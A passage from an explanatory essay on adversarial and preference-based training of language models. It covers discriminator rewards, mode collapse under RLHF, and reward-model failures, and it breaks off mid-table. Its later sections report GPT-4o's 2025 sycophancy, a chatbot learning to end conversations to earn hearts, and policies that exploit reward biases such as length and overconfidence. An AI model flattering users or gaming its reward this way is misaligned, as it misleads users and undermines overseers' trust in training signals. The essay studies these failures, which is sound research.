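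The comparison with a checker is also somewhat biased in RAL's favor. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines and reported each method's best score on the held-out questions. For Countdown-Code, a program checked GPT-5.5's reference solutions and discarded the wrong ones before training. Although the labels recorded only each solution's source, the judge's instructions for this task also stated the rules for a valid solution, including that the expression must equal the target.

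These details may explain why another experiment on the same task was less successful. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that training with only a same-size judge's reward did not meaningfully improve accuracy on Countdown-Code. Their runs lasted fewer than 120 updates, compared with thousands for RAL, and some of their reference solutions cheated.

### The frozen judge and the oysters

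RAL next trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on a task with no right answers. Every prompt gave the same instruction, which was to write a plausible abstract for a research paper. The references were 5,000 biomedical abstracts, but the instruction didn't mention biomedicine, so the generator could learn to write about it only through its reward.

Bou and colleagues compared a co-trained judge of 14 billion parameters with a frozen one, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave Haiku two advantages by showing it a real abstract next to each generated one and telling it that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The generator got a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract as the real one and 0 otherwise.

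The reward from Haiku rose steadily, but by the end of training 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The wording varied and the statistics looked convincing, but the subject was environmental toxicology, not medicine. With the co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its original level.

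The collapse fits the earlier account of a frozen discriminator, whose scores don't fall when the generator overproduces one kind of text. Every prompt was the same, so one theme could take over the whole output.

But this is weaker evidence about freezing the judge than GAD's comparison. Haiku was a different model that had never trained on the reference abstracts, and its reward was a yes or no, while RAL's was a probability. A frozen copy of RAL's own judge might have done better. The experiment mainly shows that an able general-purpose model with good instructions can still provide a poor reward.

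### Grant abstracts and human experts

In the largest experiment, a generator with 32 billion parameters wrote abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, given only their titles. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one for the same title and tried to pick the generated one. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would be wrong half the time.

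| Source of the generated abstract | Human experts fooled | Five language models fooled, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same generator before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human experts all had a PhD in a biomedical field or were studying for one. Their result for RAL has a margin of error of nine points, so they were probably guessing. But they had also struggled to identify the same generator's abstracts before RAL. If their earlier result is about as uncertain, the 11-point gain could be due to chance. The language models' results are much clearer evidence of improvement, though these models still identified RAL's abstracts about 65% of the time.

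An abstract that fools an expert is also not necessarily a good one. Bou and colleagues observed that the later abstracts were more coherent, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings and experiments designed to test them. But the generator was given only a title, so it had no findings to report. One abstract that fooled all five language models and most of the experts describes preliminary studies in which a new kidney treatment worked better in mice than a leading drug candidate. Real grant abstracts often cite such results, so a judge of authenticity rewards the generator for including them, even though the judge has only the title to check them against and can't tell whether they are true.

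A rater who knew that the findings were invented would presumably mark them down, and a preference label can record that. A reward based only on real-versus-fake labels can penalize invented findings only if something in the text shows that they are invented. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the generator and the judge.

### Were text GANs too small?

Gwern Branwen, who ran the folk-music experiment, suggested that text GANs failed largely because the networks were tiny and reinforcement learning was inefficient, and that they might work if retried at a proper scale. Branwen's essay *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* makes a similar argument about image GANs. It reports that BigGAN, a 2018 image generator, became more stable when its training data grew from about a million images to 300 million. Branwen and several collaborators also trained a version of BigGAN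 on about 110 million images without the expected instability, although a software bug limited its quality and they stopped well before training finished.

Image GANs are an imperfect guide to text GANs because they don't need a policy gradient. For text, RAL provides the best evidence that the judge's size matters, since it changed only the judge within each task. Larger judges led to higher accuracy on all three tasks, and on Countdown-Code some of the smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse as training went on. The larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the generator's errors more closely.

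In GAD, by contrast, a larger judge had made the student worse, possibly because GAD's answers were long and conversational. A stronger judge could find more stylistic signs of their source, whereas a product or a formula has almost no style. RAL's gate may also have helped by pausing the larger judges before they got too far ahead.

There is much less evidence about the size of the generator. RAL used different generators for different tasks, so its results don't isolate the effect of size. RARO uses the same model as policy and critic, so both change size together. Accuracy on DeepMath rose with size, but so did the accuracy of the untrained models and of those trained with a checker. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.7%, compared with 54.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training with a checker showed a similar drop, from 57.7% to 53.5%, so the critic probably didn't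 cause it.

The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. RAL's smallest pair, with 0.6 billion parameters in each model, reached 86% on multiplication, yet each model is smaller than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI used for its first preference experiments in 2019. By 2026, models of that size had received more training. "Too small" therefore describes the text GANs' training data better than it describes their networks alone.

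Branwen also suspected that direct training on text is so efficient that a GAN would be most useful afterward, to sharpen an ordinary language model. GAD, RARO and RAL all use it this way. Their success supports this second suggestion, but none shows that a large text GAN could learn to write from random weights.

### What the models had already learned

RARO started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Cai and colleagues chose them because they were not reasoning models, so the long searches on Countdown developed during RARO's training.

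RAL started from Qwen3 models, which could already reason at length. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models were trained first on selected worked solutions, most with verified answers, and then by reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with answer checkers. Qwen3-32B, which generated the grant abstracts, was one of these flagships. The 0.6-, 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter generators learned to reason by distillation from the flagships, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes. So answer checkers had already shaped every RAL generator, directly or through its teacher. RAL shows that real-versus-fake labels can improve a model's existing reasoning without a checker, but not that they can produce reasoning in the first place.

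Both methods also kept a KL penalty, with β at 0.001 for RARO and between 0.005 and 0.05 for RAL. Neither set of experiments removed it, so its contribution is unknown. The penalty was probably not enough to restrain the generator by itself. Even at 0.05, the formula for the best policy multiplies the starting probability of an answer with a reward of 1 by a factor about 500 million times larger than for an answer with a reward of 0. The run with the frozen Haiku judge used that setting and still collapsed onto oysters.

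Training was still hard to stabilize, even with the replay buffers, gates and slow updates. In RARO's poetry runs, the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated, and so did the quality of the poems, though it improved overall. On the grant task, RAL's judge repeatedly lost and regained accuracy as the generator found new ways to fool it. The share of language models fooled also rose and fell during the run, so the result depended partly on when training stopped.

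## Loss of variety in preference-trained models

Mode collapse was one of the main failures of early text GANs, and RLHF did not get rid of it. A preference-trained model rarely gives the same reply to every prompt, but it often gives nearly the same short story or joke to different people who ask for one. Gwern Branwen's page *Generative AI mode collapse* compares this to the collapse of other generative models, and mentions chatbots that will not write poems without rhymes.

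### Measurements of variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on human summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the model before RLHF and 16 from the model after. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and in meaning, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no real difference.

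The reward model alone can't explain the similarity across posts. When Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the supervised model, their measures of variety in wording and meaning across posts did not fall. They also saw no meaningful difference on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured variety at successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters whose developers released a copy from each stage. The researchers asked each copy to continue poems, converted the results into vectors that represent meaning, and subtracted the average similarity between the vectors from 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after direct preference optimization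 (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each of these two stages removed about half of the remaining variety, so preference labels caused only part of the loss.

Other work disagrees about the supervised stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data, and that some models' output is more varied than the text they should imitate. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the template that marks who is speaking in a chat also made answers more alike, even at high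 sampling temperatures.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known survey of finished models. The researchers sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

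A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

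Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the survey's main example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The original study had described two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers, but only 3.3% of the answers in its own data were about weaving. Answers to this request did collapse onto one idea, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

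When a prompt asks for a random choice, the correct distribution is known, so no baseline is needed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked for one of several options with equal probability, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. For some prompts, the top option's raw score (logit) was over 14 higher than the next option's, which means odds of more than a million to one. Even at a temperature of 2, the odds would be about 1,100 to 1. A comparison with base models suggested that the cause was post-training, the stages after pretraining. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a finding that this collapse gets worse at every stage of post-training, although the same models can describe the correct distribution when asked.

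### Raters prefer typical text

One possible cause is in the preference labels. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so raters may choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log ρ(y)

where u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, ρ(y) is its probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

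π*(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(u(y)/β)

Equally useful answers have the same last factor, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of ρ. If α equals β, the power is 2, so an answer that the reference model gives nine times as often as another becomes 81 times as common. This has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature, and it would happen even if the reward model predicted raters' preferences perfectly.

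To test for the bias, they used a dataset in which raters had scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, raters on average gave higher helpfulness scores to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

Some of this preference may be for real quality, since a more predictable answer can also be clearer. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 in the estimate becomes 0.0057 in the formula. If the rewards are on the same scale, odds of 9 to 1 would then rise to about 10 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 17 to 1 at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. Typicality bias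 probably contributes to the loss of variety, but it doesn't seem strong enough to be the main cause in long answers.

A preference-trained model can still produce much of its lost variety if the prompt is changed. Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu 3 after DPO, and its variety score was 10.8% when they asked for one poem at a time and about 30% when they asked for five poems with a probability for each. People who compared pairs of jokes from several models rated their variety at 1.83 out of 4 when the jokes were requested one at a time, 2.93 when five were requested together, and 3.01 when the request also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities therefore added little for jokes, but it mattered more for poems and stories. A text GAN such as SeqGAN had no prompt to change, so its users could not recover lost variety this way.

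### Rewards for single answers

A second cause would reduce variety even if raters had no bias. RLHF maximizes the average reward of individual answers, and that average doesn't depend on whether the answers differ from one another. A policy that produces one excellent joke a thousand times gets the same average reward as one that produces a thousand different jokes of equal quality.

This explains why the objective doesn't protect variety, but not why training would reduce it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the policy gradient works. They treat each complete answer as a single choice. If p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the current average, then during training

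rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Common answers get more reinforcement because they appear in more samples. Suppose a policy gives one right answer 45% of the time, another right answer 5% of the time, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. If either right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.5. The common answer still gets a larger expected update (0.45 × 0.5, compared with 0.05 × 0.5), so its probability grows relative to that of the rare one. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the common answer is about 80 times as likely as the rare one, up from 9 times at the start.

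The drift then slows, because the advantage of both answers approaches zero as mistakes disappear. Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, but with equal rewards its last stages could take a very long time. The result also depends on the idealized update. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training with a different idealized update preserves the ratio between correct answers.

One remedy is to divide each answer's reward by its share of the sampled group. If six of eight samples give one correct answer and one gives a different correct answer, the first answer's reward rises from 1 to about 1.33 and the second's rises from 1 to 8. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version found all four. This method works when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Two short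 stories are almost never identical, so each would have an equal share and the correction would have no effect unless another model first sorted the stories by theme.

### When the best policy is itself narrow

A KL penalty adds a reason for the policy to keep some of the reference model's variety. Juneja and colleagues prove that it rules out complete collapse, since the best policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. But that probability can be extremely small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculated how small by comparing two answers at a time. Dividing the formula for the best policy at one answer by the same formula at another gives

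π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)) × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives y₁ nine times as often as y₂. If their rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't reduce the reference model's imbalance. This case is common in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward.

If the common answer's reward is higher by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponential is e⁵, or about 148, so the odds rise to about 1,300 to 1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.5 means only 62% of raters would prefer the common answer, yet the best policy almost never gives the answer the other 38% would choose. At β = 0.02, the same lead would give odds of about 650 billion to 1.

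| Reward lead of the common answer | β | Odds under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | About 1,300 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | About 650 billion to 1 |

The reward model may be wrong about such small leads. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments for each of many answers and pairs of answers and found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters. Small errors in the reward can therefore determine which of several good answers survives training.

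GX-Chen and colleagues remove the imbalance by changing the rewards. If the reference model rarely produces a good answer, that answer gets a bonus large enough to make it as likely as a common good one. In the example with equal rewards, the bonus is β log 9, or 0.22 at β = 0.1. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method needs a rule for which answers count as good, and it would also raise the probability of any bad answer that the reward model wrongly scored as good.

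Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the form of the penalty matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes loss of variety in RLVR to the usual KL penalty and proposes other measures of distance. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than the direction of the KL divergence.

When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the summaries got worse and also less varied. In theory, a stronger penalty should at least keep more variety, since it pulls the best policy toward the reference model. But the formula describes the end of successful training, and their policies may still have been far from it.

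### How this differs from collapse in a GAN

Retraining a GAN's discriminator would correct the imbalance, because its scores fall for any answer the generator overproduces. A preference-trained reward model would score the common answer 0.5 points higher even at odds of 1,300 to 1.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that includes this correction. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty matches the target mixture exactly. Raters who compare two answers to one prompt can't supply such a reward, because they don't know how often the model gives each answer. Sinha and colleagues' method of dividing rewards by frequency restores part of this correction.

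Text GANs collapsed because the generator seldom sampled the rare texts that would have earned a high score, as happened with SeqGAN's small batches. A collapsed GAN has failed to reach the optimum of its objective, so better optimization should help it. An RLHF policy, by contrast, can lose variety as better optimization brings it closer to its optimum.

Collapse is also distinct from over-optimization. Leo Gao, who led the experiments with the gold reward model, considers the mode collapse of GANs largely unrelated to the effect those experiments measured. He expects less over-optimization when the judge keeps learning from new samples, as a discriminator does. Over-optimization occurs only if the judge makes mistakes, but a policy can lose variety even if the judge is correct. In the example with odds of 1,300 to 1, the common answer might be slightly better, in which case the policy's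 true quality would rise while its variety disappeared. A policy could also over-optimize and stay varied, by exploiting the judge's errors in many different ways.

Repetition and irrelevance can still occur together. RAL's generator, trained against a frozen judge, wrote almost nothing but oyster abstracts, which were both repetitive and off topic.

### VARL: a discriminator added to another reward

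If a retrained discriminator discourages overproduced text, adding one to ordinary reinforcement learning might restore variety. Damani and colleagues tested this with a method they call VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the answer passes a check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. An answer that fails the check earns nothing, however human it seems. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, so it can't succeed just by learning to recognize failures.

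One task was to write stories for prompts from Reddit. No program can check a story, so a language model judged whether it was better than a person's story for the same prompt. This makes the experiment closer to RLHF than to RLVR, with a language model in place of the human raters. The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the data included 25,000 prompts with human-written stories.

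The discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone rather than the story itself. When it read full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then alternated between getting much longer and much shorter as each model adjusted to the other, and they won fewer comparisons with human stories.

GPT-5.5, a different and stronger language model, judged the final stories. VARL raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, where 50% would be parity. Training with the check alone, without the discriminator, did slightly better on this measure.

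GPT-5.5 also sorted 200 stories from each model by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. The researchers measured the entropy of each feature, which is highest when a model uses all the categories equally often, and how far the model's mix of categories was from the human mix. Of all the methods, training with the check alone gave the lowest entropy and the greatest distance from human stories. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were much more varied and closer to the human mix.

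The discriminator helps by reducing the reward for ominous stories when the policy writes too many of them. If half of the policy's stories are ominous, compared with 10% of human ones, the best discriminator of tone gives ominous stories a score of 0.17 and other stories 0.64. An ominous story that passes the check therefore receives about a quarter of the reward that another passing story does.

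Training with the discriminator as the only reward kept the stories close to human ones but barely raised the win rate. The variety came from the discriminator, and most of the gain in quality came from the comparison with human stories. An ordinary text GAN would have had only the discriminator. Supervised fine-tuning on the human stories lowered the win rate and produced repetitive stories.

Damani and colleagues also tried to get the same result by training with the check and a KL penalty, at β values of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The strongest penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones, though not as close as VARL did, and it limited the gain in win rate. Damani and colleagues argue that the penalty works word by word, so a policy can keep the reference model's phrasing while telling the same kind of story every time.

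These results come from one model and one set of prompts. The discriminator's input also included information about style and tone, which are among the features the researchers later measured, so VARL may have improved most on the qualities it was trained to match. The test set had 200 prompts, so the 200 stories probably measure variety across prompts rather than among repeated answers to the same prompt.

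### When less variety does no harm

For many tasks, training is meant to remove some variety. If a base model answers a factual question correctly 60% of the time and gives assorted wrong answers otherwise, a model that always gives the correct answer is less varied and more useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity means random, unhelpful responses. A person who wants one summary of a document doesn't need 15 others, and may prefer to get the same summary when asking again.

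Kirk and colleagues recommend choosing a training method to suit the application. RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar instructions, so it suits a chatbot whose users may ask anything. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be better for writing stories, generating attacks to test another model's safety, and sampling many answers and keeping the best.

Individual users may also be content with answers that are too similar across users. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment in which help from generative AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, which someone reading only one of them would not have noticed.

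Repetition does more direct harm when a model's output becomes training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models each write 1,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned smaller models on worked solutions to them. The smaller models' average test accuracy was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% when the problems had been requested one at a time, but rose to 37.5% when they had been requested in batches of five, over several turns and with a stated confidence for each.

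## The GPT-4o sycophancy episode and other reward-model failures

Besides mode collapse, text GANs had two problems that also occur in RLHF. The generator could exploit shallow cues that the discriminator relied on, and the discriminator could saturate, giving every sample nearly the same score. The best-known case of exploitation in RLHF involved ChatGPT.

### The April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to limit the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took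 about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

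A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the user-feedback signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on user feedback, the honest reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.74. With 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published the weighting it used. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's account is therefore plausible but not confirmed by a controlled experiment.

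Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had been partly trained on. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

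Afterward, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try updates early, and base feedback more on long-term satisfaction. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI later reported significant progress in minimizing sycophancy.

### Hearts and goodbyes

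Meta ran a more controlled experiment with a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

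| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to try to end conversations. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, including to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

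Han and colleagues had used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in heart reactions. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts. A farewell is a useful sign of a satisfied user only if the policy hasn't learned to produce farewells to raise its score.

The researchers had also made sure that the reward model did not depend much on length. This kept the length of replies from changing by more than 2%, but it did not address goodbyes.

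### How training amplifies agreement

A small bias in the reward can cause a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the change from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every reply either agrees with it or corrects it. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M₁/M₀

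where M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies and M₀ is the same average over its correcting replies.

If agreeing replies all score 0.5 points higher than correcting ones and β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would then agree 97% of the time. One that agreed once in 10,000 times would still agree only about 1.5% of the time, so a model that very reliably gives the right answer has some protection. When scores vary within each group, the highest ones count most, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting replies score better on average.

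To see how common such a bias is, Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. More optimization can therefore increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the reward.

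The paper also conjectures that a rater who shares a user's mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it, and that this should happen most often when the rater is the user. This bears on the GPT-4o episode because thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the message, whereas a paid rater can judge replies to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues did not test whether this effect makes a model more sycophantic.

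### Length, lists and confidence

Reward models trained on paid raters' choices also rely on shallow cues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. Reward models and language models used as graders chose between versions, and their choices were compared with the majority choice of three people. The models chose the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all the features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

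People mostly shared the preference for lists, and reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The disagreement was over 50% for unnecessary jargon and for vague answers. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time and reward models chose it about as often, but the graders chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who relies on such a grader to test for sycophancy could therefore miss it.

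Part of the exaggeration follows from how a reward model works. Even if it estimates raters' mild preference correctly, training can turn that preference into a fixed habit of the policy. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this tendency would score the list 0.64 points higher every time it compared two answers that differed only in format. In training at β = 0.1, that difference would multiply the policy's odds of producing a list by about 600.

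Developers have tried to remove these biases, sometimes creating new problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using short and long versions of the correct answers. The oldest model was much better at choosing the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long.

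Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers also lowered their scores, reducing the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. InstructGPT had the opposite problem when it answered the pumpkin question evasively, so the direction of a bias can depend on the data and the instructions given to raters.

To measure agreement with users, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This bias was the hardest to remove. For length and hedging, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal features that separated answers with the trait from answers without it, then subtracted that direction before calculating the score. For agreement, the same technique reduced agreement with users who were right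 as well as users who were wrong.

Successfully correcting one reward-model bias can lead a language model to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Their explanation is that reward models score confident answers highly, so when longer answers were penalized, the Llama model raised its score by sounding more certain.

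The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect this. The same corrected reward model can improve one starting policy and worsen another, even though its test scores are identical in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend training a policy against the corrected reward model and measuring several other biases in that policy's answers. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed had enough reported evidence to show that it removed one bias without causing another.

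### Exploitation in GANs and in RLHF

The goodbyes resemble the overlong answers that GAD's student wrote when trained against a frozen discriminator. In both cases, the judge's score rose while the text got worse in one obvious way. This happened because a feature that went with good scores in the judge's training data became misleading once the policy could add it to any text.

But retraining works differently in GANs and RLHF. A retrained discriminator lowers the score of anything the generator writes more often than people do, including goodbyes, whereas preference labels don't specify how often a feature should appear. New comparisons would probably correct a reward model that overvalued repeated goodbyes, because raters would find them annoying. They would not correct a preference for flattery if raters really like being flattered, and collecting more thumbs-up ratings on a flattering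 GPT-4o's responses might have strengthened it. In that case, the reward model has learned its labels correctly, and the problem is what the labels measure.

This limits what technical safeguards can do. Several reward models can check one another, but Ono and colleagues cite evidence that a policy still exploits a cue that all of them reward. Miao and colleagues also used their reward model's summary vectors to detect exploitation, by measuring the share of answers whose vectors lie so far from the starting model's that fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be as distant. Developers can stop training when this share rises. This method would probably catch repeated goodbyes more easily than slightly warmer agreement, which stays close to how the model already writes. OpenAI's remedies relied more on other reward signals and on testers whose opinions were not part of the training data.

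### When all rewards are nearly equal

SeqGAN's training stalled when its discriminator confidently rejected every sample. The same can happen with any reward, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove. For a single prompt, let s be the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own answers. Then

size of the average gradient ≤ C × s^(2/3)

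where C depends on the length of the answers and on how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, this upper limit falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a policy whose answers are all equally bad gets as little signal as one whose answers are all equally good.

PPO has the same limit at the start of each round of updates. Common optimizers enlarge small gradients, but they rescale the whole batch together, so prompts with varied rewards still outweigh prompts whose rewards barely vary.

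Razin and colleagues examined seven text datasets. In three of them, a pretrained model's answers to many prompts all received nearly the same low reward. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to these prompts, and raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature or adding a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. A short period of supervised fine-tuning worked better, because maximum likelihood can raise the probability of a good answer that the model never samples. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them. SeqGAN's likelihood pretraining and InstructGPT's demonstrations probably helped partly because they made good answers more likely before reinforcement learning began.

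GRPO's rescaling prevents small reward differences from producing small updates, but it can't create a difference when all the rewards are equal. The table shows the weights for four answers to one prompt. The middle column subtracts the group's average reward, as in Dr. GRPO, the variant Ono and colleagues used. The last column also divides by the standard deviation, as in ordinary GRPO.

| Rewards | Reward minus average | GRPO weights |
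|---|---|---|
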